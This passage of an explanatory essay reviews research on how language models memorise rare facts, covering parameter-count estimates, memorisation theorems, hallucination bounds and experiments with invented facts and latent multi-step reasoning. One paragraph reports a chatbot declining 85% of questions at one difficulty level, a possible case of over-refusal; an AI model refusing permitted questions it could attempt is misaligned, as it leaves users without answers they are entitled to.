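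Estimates of how many parameters a model needs to store the long tail of real facts vary widely. Lu and colleagues, cited by Basareh and colleagues, estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. Basareh and colleagues think that figure is too high because the models had not trained for long enough. Allen-Zhu and Li consider 7 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many, sufficient for Wikipedia and textbooks, although the two estimates cover different material.

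### Inferring a model's size from rare facts

If obscure facts take up model capacity, a larger model should store more of them. In work first released in April 2026, Li tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many were about when institutions were founded or what little-known computer scientists researched. In the revised version, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

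Li also used this relationship to estimate the sizes of models whose developers have not disclosed their parameter counts. Li first estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code had raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the description in Li's paper, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had helped produce the work in about four days and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15 trillion, which is too wide to be of much use.

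Newer open models know about as much as older ones of the same size. This is a more important result, and it held up in every check that Sturgeon and Chan made. Li compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found a gain of 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge per parameter had grown as quickly as general ability per parameter, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. On GPQA-Diamond, which depends more on reasoning than Li's questions do, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month.

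New small models therefore seem to recall at least as many facts as old small models, but they recall fewer than the older, larger models whose reasoning scores they now match. Some chatbots appear to have lost knowledge between versions, but part of the drop may come from more frequent refusals, which Li's scoring treats like wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it declined to answer 85% of the questions at one difficult level, compared with 15% for the older model.

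The long tail includes obscure facts about famous subjects, which models may not store. For the most prominent subjects in Li's set, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47% of the time. Li's explanation is that most texts that mention a famous bridge give its name but not the year it opened.

### Do facts crowd out other abilities?

Li's comparison over time gives some indirect evidence. Small models became much better at reasoning without knowing fewer facts, so the capacity taken up by facts can't have been the main limit on the older models' reasoning. Small models might still have improved more with fewer facts to store.

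Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied crowding more directly, but between different tasks instead of between facts and reasoning. The team includes researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In their simplest setting, a network learns several tasks at once and has room for a limited number of features. They prove that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility:

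utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature matters to that task

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and each task has five features with relative importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Multiplying importance by the task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04 for the common task's features, while the rare task's most important feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features uses all four for the common task, and it learns a feature for the rare task only when it has room for a fifth.

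A small network learns a little from each example of the rare task, but updates from common tasks overwrite what it learned before the next example arrives. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so they cause only weak updates and what it learned from the rare example survives. To test this explanation, the researchers withheld the rare task for long stretches and then presented many examples at once, keeping the total number of examples the same. Longer gaps harmed small networks much more than large ones.

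A similar pattern appeared in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. These models trained on ordinary text mixed with small amounts of two artificial tasks, which were comparing tokens by a hidden order and adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. Larger models could learn the tasks when they appeared much less often in the training data, and did better on examples they had not seen in training. Updates from ordinary text often interfered with the comparison task in a 20-million-parameter model but hardly affected it in a 1-billion-parameter model.

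These results make it plausible that crowding affects small models, but they don't show that facts are the cause. By the utility rule, one obscure fact should not displace a common reasoning skill, because the fact is worth so little. But frequently repeated material of any kind could displace a rare skill. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model the rare task more often may be a more efficient remedy than making the model larger.

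Obscure facts that a model never learns can still reduce how much else it stores. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the model had stored about a twentieth of what it stored without this junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, it had stored somewhat less than a model without junk had after 100. Junk that repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people did no harm. When the researchers put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the model trained with the harmful junk stored about half as much after 100 exposures as it did without junk, instead of a twentieth. They did not test whether the junk also affected reasoning.

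Karpathy's idea that a poor memory forces a learner to look for patterns also has some support. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised it until their capacity was full, and only then began to generalise. However, they filled that capacity by adding more text. Removing facts while keeping the model the same size would leave more room to memorise whatever remains.

A developer with a fixed training budget has to divide it between more parameters and more text. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) calls a skill "capacity-hungry" if it does best with more parameters than the usual optimum, and "data-hungry" if it does best with more text. It compares knowledge questions with coding, which its authors suspected would scale differently. Li's results suggest that rare facts depend heavily on capacity, so a developer who wants a small model can expect to lose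 them first.

### Storing a fact and computing with it

A stored fact takes up memory even when it isn't being used, but the computation for each token depends on how many weights the model uses for that token, which can be far fewer than it has in total. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only one or a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of its parameters for any one token. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as many bits per parameter as this model, counting all the parameters in both.

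The pattern also holds outside controlled experiments. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual scores, while the number used for each token explained 41%. Some newer designs explicitly divide their capacity between computation and lookup.

Extra computation can't make up for a missing fact. When Li compared 30 models with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode, reasoning raised the score by an average of 2.3 points. It helped most with moderately obscure facts and made no difference to the most obscure ones, which suggests that it helps a model retrieve what it has stored. A model that uses tools can escape the capacity limit by looking up the rest in an external store. Without such a store, a mixture-of-experts model can still keep facts such as the kings of England, Goedecke's example, in weights that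 stay mostly idle while it sorts email, but those weights still take up memory on the machine that runs it.

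## When good prediction requires memorising

Theorists have shown that, under some conditions, a learner that picks up general patterns but ignores rare cases loses accuracy. Rare facts seem to take up most of the capacity that language models use for facts, so a developer might want to train a model that ignores them. The proofs concern simplified learning problems, and not all of their assumptions hold for language models.

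### Why a learner can't ignore rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) tried to explain why the most accurate image and text classifiers fit nearly all of their training labels, even those of odd or mislabelled examples. He treats data as a mixture of many small groups. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings. Some groups are common, but many others appear only once or not at all in the training data. A learner often can't label a group correctly until it has seen an example from that group.

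If a group appears only once in the training data, it may be moderately rare and likely to come up again, or so rare that it never will. Memorising the label helps only in the first case. The learner can't distinguish the two cases from a single example, so it has to memorise the label in both.

An example adapted from the paper shows the size of the effect. A learner trains on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about people, and nobody could work out any of the answers from the others. Half of all questions are about 500 lesser-known people, and the other half are about 500,000 obscure ones.

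| | Lesser-known people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a question concerns a given person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| People who appear exactly once in training | about 184 | about 500 |
| Share of new questions that concern those people | 18.4% | 0.05% |

A learner that memorises every answer has to guess only about people it has never seen. They account for 68% of new questions, so its error rate is 34.2%. If it doesn't memorise answers about the 684 people who appeared once, it has to guess about them too, and its error rate rises to 43.4%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 184 lesser-known people among them. Forgetting the other 500, who are obscure, would raise the error rate by only 0.025 percentage points, but after one mention each, the learner can't tell the obscure people from the lesser-known ones.

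Feldman calls an example that is the only one from its group a singleton. In its simplest form, his theorem is

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group, and E is an average over groups. τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group that appears exactly once in the training examples, which is about 0.00027 in the example. A learner that guesses gets 342 of the 684 singletons wrong, and 342 × 0.00027 is about 0.092, which matches the increase in the error rate.

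Forgetting singletons raises the error rate substantially if many groups have a frequency near 1/n, but hardly at all if every rare group is far rarer than that. Feldman also calculates the increase under Zipf's law, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and guessing on them raises the error rate on yes-or-no labels from 8.5% to about 12.5%. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the information in web text as roughly following this law, so this kind of distribution is plausible for language models.

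Experiments on real data broadly support the theory. Feldman counts an example's label as memorised if the learner gets it right after training on that example but would probably have got it wrong otherwise. He and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing such examples from image datasets made the trained models significantly less accurate. Privacy methods that limit the influence of any single example also reduce accuracy, mostly on unusual cases. A model trained with one such method scored 82.7% on photographed house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same kind of model without the limit. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first test of the theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts its results as support.

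When a group has many different members, the theorem also requires that learning one member helps with the rest. The weaker this transfer is, the less a learner loses by forgetting. Language models often transfer facts poorly from one wording to another, so memorising a fact in a single wording may help less than the theorem implies. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a learner may be able to combine rare items it has memorised, so memorising could also help more.

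### Keeping details that turn out to be useless

Feldman's learner needs to keep only the label of a rare example. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) constructs tasks in which an accurate learner has to keep nearly everything about many of its examples, including irrelevant details.

One task is a simplified form of next-word prediction. Each group has its own string of d random bits. A training example gives the group's number and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, with a few bits flipped by noise. In the test, the learner gets another beginning of the same group's string and must predict the next bit.

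Suppose the only training example from group 7 is 10110. If the test string is 10, the best prediction is 1, and if it is 1011, the best prediction is 0. The learner doesn't know in advance where the test string will stop, so it has to store all five bits. Noise may have flipped some of them, but the learner can't tell which ones from a single example, so it has to store the noise as well.

In the other task, each group has fixed values for a few features, while the rest vary at random. The learner has to identify which group a new example belongs to. Again, one example isn't enough to show which features matter, so the learner needs all of that example's features.

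For both tasks, Brown and colleagues prove that any learner with nearly the best possible accuracy satisfies

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

X is the training data (n examples of d bits each), M is the trained model, and P is the true distribution that the data come from. The left side measures how many bits M reveals about X to somebody who already knows P. That person already knows everything about the groups, so these bits concern only details specific to this sample. The right side shows that their number grows at least in proportion to nd, the size of the training set. The result applies to every training algorithm and every kind of model. In experiments on the second task, simple attacks on trained classifiers recovered more than 97% of the singletons' bits on average.

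These tasks are artificial. The groups are independent, so knowing about one never helps with another, whereas someone who knows about several countries can guess a good deal about the next. Brown and colleagues also match the amount of data to the number of groups. When the two are equal, about 37% of the examples are singletons. With many more examples per group, the singletons disappear, and a far smaller model can be just as accurate on some of the tasks.

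Brown and colleagues believe that weaker versions of the result hold without independent groups, as long as each example mixes useful and useless details that the learner can't tell apart. According to the 2025 survey, it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), which continues this line of work, also links the need to memorise to having only one relevant sample. The argument therefore applies much better to an obscure passage that appears once in the training text than to the capital of France. That fact appears in so many different sentences that a model has many chances to separate it from the wording.

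### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

With their rules-and-facts model, Farné and colleagues calculate how much recalling facts interferes with learning a rule.

Each input x is a list of d random numbers. For most inputs the label follows the rule

y = sign(w\*·x)

where w\* is a hidden list of weights. For a fraction ε of the inputs, the label is the result of a coin toss. The simplest learner predicts sign(w·x) and adjusts w. If it finds w\* exactly, it applies the rule perfectly but gets half of the facts wrong. To fit more of the facts, it has to move w away from w\*, so this learner can't do both tasks well.

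A learner with more capacity first turns each input into a large number of fixed nonlinear features. When that number is very large, only two properties of the features affect the result, and a simple formula for the similarity of two inputs captures both:

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

Here ρ is 1 when an input is compared with itself and close to 0 for two different random inputs. The first term lets the learner pick up the rule, which is linear. Squaring a number close to 0 makes it much smaller, so the second term matters mostly when an input is compared with itself. The learner can use this second term to memorise an arbitrary label for one training input with little effect on its predictions for others.

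The learner also has a penalty on large weights. As the penalty approaches zero, any learner with a positive μ⋆ memorises every fact. But the penalty that is best for learning the rule is often higher, and then some facts are lost. For learners that minimise squared error, Farné and colleagues show that the two aims coincide exactly when

μ⋆²/μ₁² = π / (2(1−ε)²) − 1

This ratio should be about 0.94 if 10% of the labels are facts, 1.45 if 20% are and 5.3 if 50% are, so a learner with more facts to store needs to devote more of its capacity to memorising. If the ratio is too low, tuning the learner for the rule makes it forget facts. If it is too high, the learner recalls all the facts but applies the rule less accurately.

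Memorising adds very little error on the rule when the ratio of training examples to dimensions is right. When facts make up 10% of the training examples and there are about 2.2 examples per dimension, the learner recalls every fact and misapplies the rule to 20.8% of new inputs, compared with a lowest possible error of 20.1%.

This small gap grows in relative terms as data increases. A hundred times as much data eventually cuts the learner's error to about a tenth, while the best possible error falls to about a hundredth. Farné and colleagues describe a way to reach the faster rate, but it would not store the facts. They leave open whether any network can do both.

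In their test on image data, they labelled cats and dogs correctly and cars at random. They trained a four-layer network, then froze everything except the last step and tuned that step for accuracy on new cats and dogs. The tuned network still recalled the random labels of all 1,228 cars. The theory doesn't yet explain how training produces such a network, and spare capacity may not always be enough. Badhe and colleagues cite work in which small models tended to learn rules, while larger ones stored facts but were worse at applying the rules to new cases.

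The random labels in this model contain no information about the rule, so memorising them can't help the learner find it. The model therefore shows that one network can hold both rules and facts, whereas Feldman's result concerns cases where memorising improves accuracy on new examples.

### Facts seen once and false answers

Counting singletons also helps predict how often a model will state falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed this for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are about people whose birthday appears only once.

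If we pick one of the 100 million statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the text. So if users ask about people as often as the text mentions them, about 20% of new questions should concern somebody whose birthday the model has never seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. The same reasoning works in the example adapted from Feldman, where 684 of the 1,000 training questions were singletons and 68% of new questions concerned people the learner had not seen.

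A model that always answers will be wrong about unfamiliar birthdays 364 times out of 365. Its error rate will be about 20% even if it has memorised every birthday in the training text, and higher if it has forgotten some. Memorising more facts therefore reduces this kind of error, but only to a limit that depends on which facts are missing from the text.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

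error ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of singletons, m is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration and is zero for a calibrated model. With s = 0.2, m = 364 and N = 100 million, the two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so a calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model errs at most about 20.1% of the time, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

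The last term, δ, allows for a model that makes no errors. It is the difference between how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a reasonably high probability and how often those answers appear in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model that is systematically too confident or too hesitant could lower its training penalty by rescaling its probabilities.

A model that gives the correct birthday when it knows it and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors. The training text in this example always gives a date, so the model departs from it on the 20% of questions where it says "I don't know", and δ is 0.2. The bound then falls below zero, which allows an error rate of zero.

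Kalai and colleagues consider such errors inevitable only in base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. They point out that a system that used only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never make a false statement. To stop tests from rewarding guesses, they suggest telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. With a 90% threshold, a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 9, and "I don't know" would score 0. Guessing a stranger's birthday would then lose almost 9 points on average.

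The formula is more useful as a guide to what causes errors than as a forecast for a particular model. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes an attempt to turn the original bound into an exact equation, in which the weights on singletons and miscalibration varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. According to *Innovation* (2026), the original analysis also includes an error term that grows with the size of the training text relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. Its bound is therefore informative only when the missing statements far outnumber those in the text.

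### What changes when the model need not answer alone

Feldman's learner has to label every example and cannot look anything up. If it could abstain, forgetting singletons would lead to unanswered questions instead of wrong answers. In the example with 1,000 questions, it would leave unanswered about 18% of new questions that a learner with a full memory gets right. Whether that is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

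A learner that can look things up may avoid even the gaps. If it could consult the 1,000 training questions and their answers, it would do just as well without storing any of them in its weights. The result of Brown and colleagues still applies in a sense, because it covers everything that training produces. A database built from the training text would count as part of the model, so moving facts there would not reduce the total information stored. The theorem does not cover a search engine that already exists.

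A language model that can look things up may still have a reason to make up an answer. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds no clear answer, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing.

The theorems also assume a better memory than language models have. Feldman's best learner can keep a fact after one mention and can store any number of them, whereas language models need many exposures and have limited capacity. His calculation therefore doesn't account for the possibility that storing a fact displaces something more useful.

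Perhaps the most important assumption is that the learner should do well on new data that resemble its training data. By that standard, a model without rare facts is worse, because it can't predict the names and dates that appear in ordinary text. A developer who wants a cognitive core might accept this loss if the model could still reason well. The theorems don't show whether it could, because the arbitrary facts in them don't help the learner answer any other question.

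## Whether stored facts help or hurt reasoning

Karpathy told Patel that AI agents struggle with tasks unlike anything on the internet, and that they might cope better if they had less knowledge to rely on. Researchers can test part of this idea on ordinary models by replacing real facts in a document with invented ones. A model should do equally well with both versions if it works from the document, but worse with the invented facts if it relies on memory.

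### Matched questions about real and invented facts

For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) collected 100 short documents on well-known subjects, most of them openings of Wikipedia articles, and prepared 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each document, replacing the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept these versions coherent. Events had to stay in the same order, and if nine injured and five dead made up fourteen casualties in the original, the new numbers also had to add up. An AI model drafted the material and 15 people corrected it, which took about two hours per document.

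Some questions could be answered with a fact stated in the document. Others required arithmetic, reasoning about dates or another kind of inference. For example, one invented country gained its freedom in 1938 and a new government in 1949, and the model had to work out how many years passed between the two events. Models were instructed to use only the document.

All nine models did worse on the invented versions. These are the overall scores, in per cent, for five of them:

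| Model | Real facts | Invented facts | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 78% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 36% |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 6% |

The overall drop across all nine models was between 1.3 and 5.3 percentage points. It rose to between 6.5 and 8.1 points on reasoning questions whose answers changed along with the facts. The paper's headline figure of 15.7 points comes from one small model on one type of question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes so few mistakes on real documents that a drop of a few points nearly doubled its error rate.

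### What could explain the drop

Tighidet and colleagues found little evidence for the simplest explanation, that models skip the reasoning and recite an answer they remember. If models did this, their wrong answers about the invented versions should often be the right answers for the originals, but this was true of only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions. The invented names may have given the models nothing to remember, so the researchers also tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still about 2% to 3%.

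Memory might also help a model that misreads a real document, because the model may already know the right answer. It has no such help with an invented document, so its performance would drop without any recited answers. The test with real names counts against this explanation too, though less decisively. If memory were strong enough to make up for a misreading, the model should sometimes have given the outdated answer when the numbers changed.

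Part of the drop may have little to do with reasoning, because all nine models also did worse at finding answers that the document stated outright, six of them significantly. A model has probably never seen the tokens of an invented name together, so the name may be harder to track and reproduce. When the right answer was the same in both versions, only three models did significantly worse on reasoning questions, which fits this explanation. But invented names can't explain the whole drop, because changing only the numbers and dates also lowered one model's score on questions with unchanged answers, by 4.5 points.

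Two further checks failed to identify the cause. In OLMo-3 7B Think, the drop was no larger for documents whose names were common in the training text. Longer reasoning didn't remove the drop. GPT-OSS 20B scored 3.1 points lower on invented facts when it reasoned briefly and 4.4 points lower when it reasoned at length, though the difference between the two drops was within the margin of error.

The best evidence of harm in this study comes from documents that mixed real and invented facts, where what a model remembers can contradict what it reads. In six of the seven models, accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% of the facts were invented. It was higher when all of them were invented, but always by less than one point, which is too small a difference to be sure of.

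These results show that models depend on familiarity, but they give only weak support to Karpathy's view that knowledge holds models back. If a model does worse with invented facts, knowing the real ones was helping it. The experiment can't show whether the same model would have reasoned better had it never learned them. Testing that would require comparing models that have learned different amounts of factual knowledge, such as models trained on restricted text.

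### Known facts that a model cannot use

Stored facts can also fail to influence reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on varied biographies of 100,000 invented people, until the models could state nearly everyone's date of birth and 98% of their university subjects. They then trained the models on questions about half of the people that required one further step, and tested them on the other half. Some questions compared two people's subjects by an arbitrary "luckiness" score assigned to each of 100 subjects.

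The models either answered at once or stated the relevant facts first, as in "October; September. No." They scored as follows, in per cent:

| Question | Baseline | Answer at once | Facts stated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month an even number? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Was one person born in a later month than the other? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Is one person's subject luckier than the other's? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
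| How much luckier is it? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

Even the good score for birth months took a surprising amount of training. A model needs to learn only which six of the twelve months are even, yet after training on questions about 10,000 people it was right 75.9% of the time. For comparing subjects, 2.5 million training examples barely raised a larger model above chance. Training the models to state the facts first did little to help when they later had to answer immediately. They also failed almost completely to name a person from details of that person's life, another case of the reversal curse.

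GPT-4 also had trouble reasoning with stored facts. It gave the right date of birth for 99% of about 4,800 well-known people, but when it had to say whether someone was born in an even month without first writing the date, it was right 50.7% of the time. It could tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing the sum down, so the difficulty was in using a fact from its weights. The fact may reach the last token position only in the upper layers, leaving few layers to process it. Once the model has written "October", the word is part of its input and every layer can use it.

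Allen-Zhu and Li reported that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B still failed on such questions in October 2024, and suggested that the limitation might be inherent in language models. More recent models have partly overcome it. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models to answer immediately questions that combine known facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of the three-step questions right, but no model did much better than chance on four steps. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, so he counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The service he used may not always have returned the reasoning, so there is a small chance that Gemini's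 scores are too high.

Facts in the prompt are still easier to combine than facts in the weights. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables containing every fact it might need, and repeated the question and tables several times, the model correctly answered all the two-step and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step ones. He notes that this turns the task into matching strings, which needs no knowledge. But the result suggests that a model that looks facts up may sometimes reason with them better than one that has memorised them.

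### Why newly learned facts stay isolated

Models have particular trouble with facts they learn after pretraining. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two of these facts without writing out the steps, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew.

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to find out why they fail to generalise from memorised facts. They fine-tuned six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on obscure biomedical and academic facts. For example, a model learns that a certain gene is active in embryos and that a certain drug acts on that gene, and must then name the drug that acts on a gene active in embryos. The models recalled 97% to 100%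 of the single facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the chained questions correctly. They answered 77% to 98% correctly when they had to find the one thing that two facts had in common, because the answer was then also the answer to a question they had memorised.

The researchers suspected that the models held the necessary information in layers where the rest of the computation couldn't use it. To test this, they ran a chained question, copied the hidden state for the subject's name from one layer, and inserted it into another layer of the same model on the same question, which added no outside information. They tried every pair of layers. With the best pair, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 7.8% to 44.0%, and across all the models and both subject areas it rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. Inserting a state from an unrelated fact raised Qwen's accuracy only to 15.0%.

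The most useful hidden states came from early or late layers and worked best when the researchers moved them into the middle ones. This fits the earlier example of Claude 3.5 Haiku getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The model has to identify Texas while there are still layers left that can look up its capital. Ordinary training does little to make a new fact available that early. Once the model can answer the single question, its penalty is close to zero and its weights almost stop changing, even if the fact is stored in the wrong place for other uses.

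Dai, Rao and colleagues therefore added a term to the training penalty:

penalty = usual penalty + λ · |h_mid − h_late|² / |h_late|²

Here h_mid and h_late are the hidden states for the subject's name in a middle layer and a later one, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Training moves the middle state towards the later one, which it treats as fixed. With λ = 1, this nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about 20% in two Llama 3.2 models, without harming recall of the single facts.

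The figures from copying states are an upper limit, because the researchers needed the right answers to choose the best layers. Even then, many chained questions remained unsolved. The models were also small and saw each new fact in a narrow form, whereas pretraining presents common facts in many contexts. Still, the study shows that a model can memorise a fact without being able to use it to reason about related questions.

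### Reasoning as a way to remember

Writing out intermediate steps helps a model use facts it can already state, and can also help it recall facts it otherwise fails to state. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, researchers at Google and the Technion tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original article up to the point where the fact appears, typically about 100 words. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction, without that context.

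The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11% or 12% when they could reason first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but couldn't recall without it, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. It therefore seems mainly to help models recall facts they have already stored.

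The two definitions make the gap look wider, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as not known after one failed question. The opening of an article may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The comparison between well-known and obscure subjects is more informative, because the same definitions apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the articles and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-visited fifth and 63.3% of those from the least-visited fifth.

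These results seem to conflict with Li's finding that reasoning hardly helps with the most obscure facts, but Li's facts may have been more obscure than the Google study's. Li's hardest questions were about things such as the research topics of little-known computer scientists, which a model may never have stored. Even the least-visited Wikipedia articles in the Google study are probably better represented in training text.

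Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps with questions that need only one fact. They gave two sets of 1,000 questions to models whose reasoning could be switched on or off. Reasoning helped about as much on simple questions as on those that needed several steps. It also increased the chance that a model would find the right answer at least once in 100 attempts, so it did more than make an already likely answer slightly more likely.

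Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single "Let me think" helped less. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens on the harder set, and no amount of filler helped as much as real reasoning.

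The rest came from recalling related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model named the wrong man. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers took the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the others to the model with reasoning switched off. It again answered Birendra, whereas with filler text of the same length it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, the recalled facts helped considerably more than filler did.

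This method depends on the recalled facts being true. On the harder set, the model's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts whose recalled facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

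Facts may therefore be harder to remove selectively than Karpathy's proposal for a cognitive core implies. If a model recalls Birendra partly by recalling the nine kings before him, then deleting the obscure kings could make the better-known Birendra harder to recall. Deleting obscure facts could thus weaken the basic curriculum of facts that Karpathy wants models to keep. The tests measured only recall, so they don't show that deleting the kings would make a model worse at mathematics or planning.

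### What the comparison with people can show

Patel remarked that children remember little of their early years but learn languages easily, while models can recite Wikipedia and are slow to grasp abstract concepts. Karpathy saw some truth in this, and added that a model can recite a random sequence after seeing it once or twice, which no person could do.

Karpathy's idea that a poor memory makes people look for patterns is a hypothesis, and neither he nor Patel cited an experiment that tests it. Children differ from language models in far more than memory. Earlier in the same conversation, Karpathy warned against comparing models with animals, because evolution has equipped animals with a great deal before they learn anything. If that is why children learn well, taking memories away from a model would not make it learn like a child.

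Psychologists have found that stored knowledge can help considerably. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, so they don't have to remember each piece separately.

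Recht and Leslie found something similar in reading. In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (1988), they gave 64 schoolchildren a passage describing part of a baseball game. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball remembered and summarised the passage better than good readers who knew little. The children who knew more about baseball may also have differed in other ways, such as their interest in the subject, because the researchers did not assign knowledge at random.

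Both studies count against the idea that a good thinker needs an empty memory. But most of the knowledge involved is closer to concepts than to arbitrary facts. A chess master recognises patterns that recur in thousands of games, and a child who understands baseball knows how plays usually unfold. Neither relies much on arbitrary facts such as players' birthdays. A cognitive core is meant to keep such general knowledge, so the studies support Karpathy's exception for a basic curriculum more than they support storing the long tail of facts.

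The documents Tighidet and colleagues invented separate general knowledge from stored facts better. A passage about an imaginary space programme still describes launches, crews and missions, so a model can use what it knows about space programmes in general. It can't use only the particular names, dates and numbers it has memorised, and its accuracy falls by a few points. The human studies have no matching condition, such as a baseball passage about invented players, so they don't show whether people's accuracy would fall more or less.

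The comparison with people may be more useful for describing recall than for deciding what a model should remember. Karpathy calls knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" and compares the text in the prompt to working memory, which fits Greenblatt's finding that models combine facts more easily when the facts are in the prompt. The Google researchers compare facts that a model recalls only by reasoning to a word on the tip of the tongue, which people often find by thinking about related things. They say they are not claiming that models work as human memory does. Similar failures in models and people don't show that a remedy for one would work for the other.

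## Removing memorisation from a trained model

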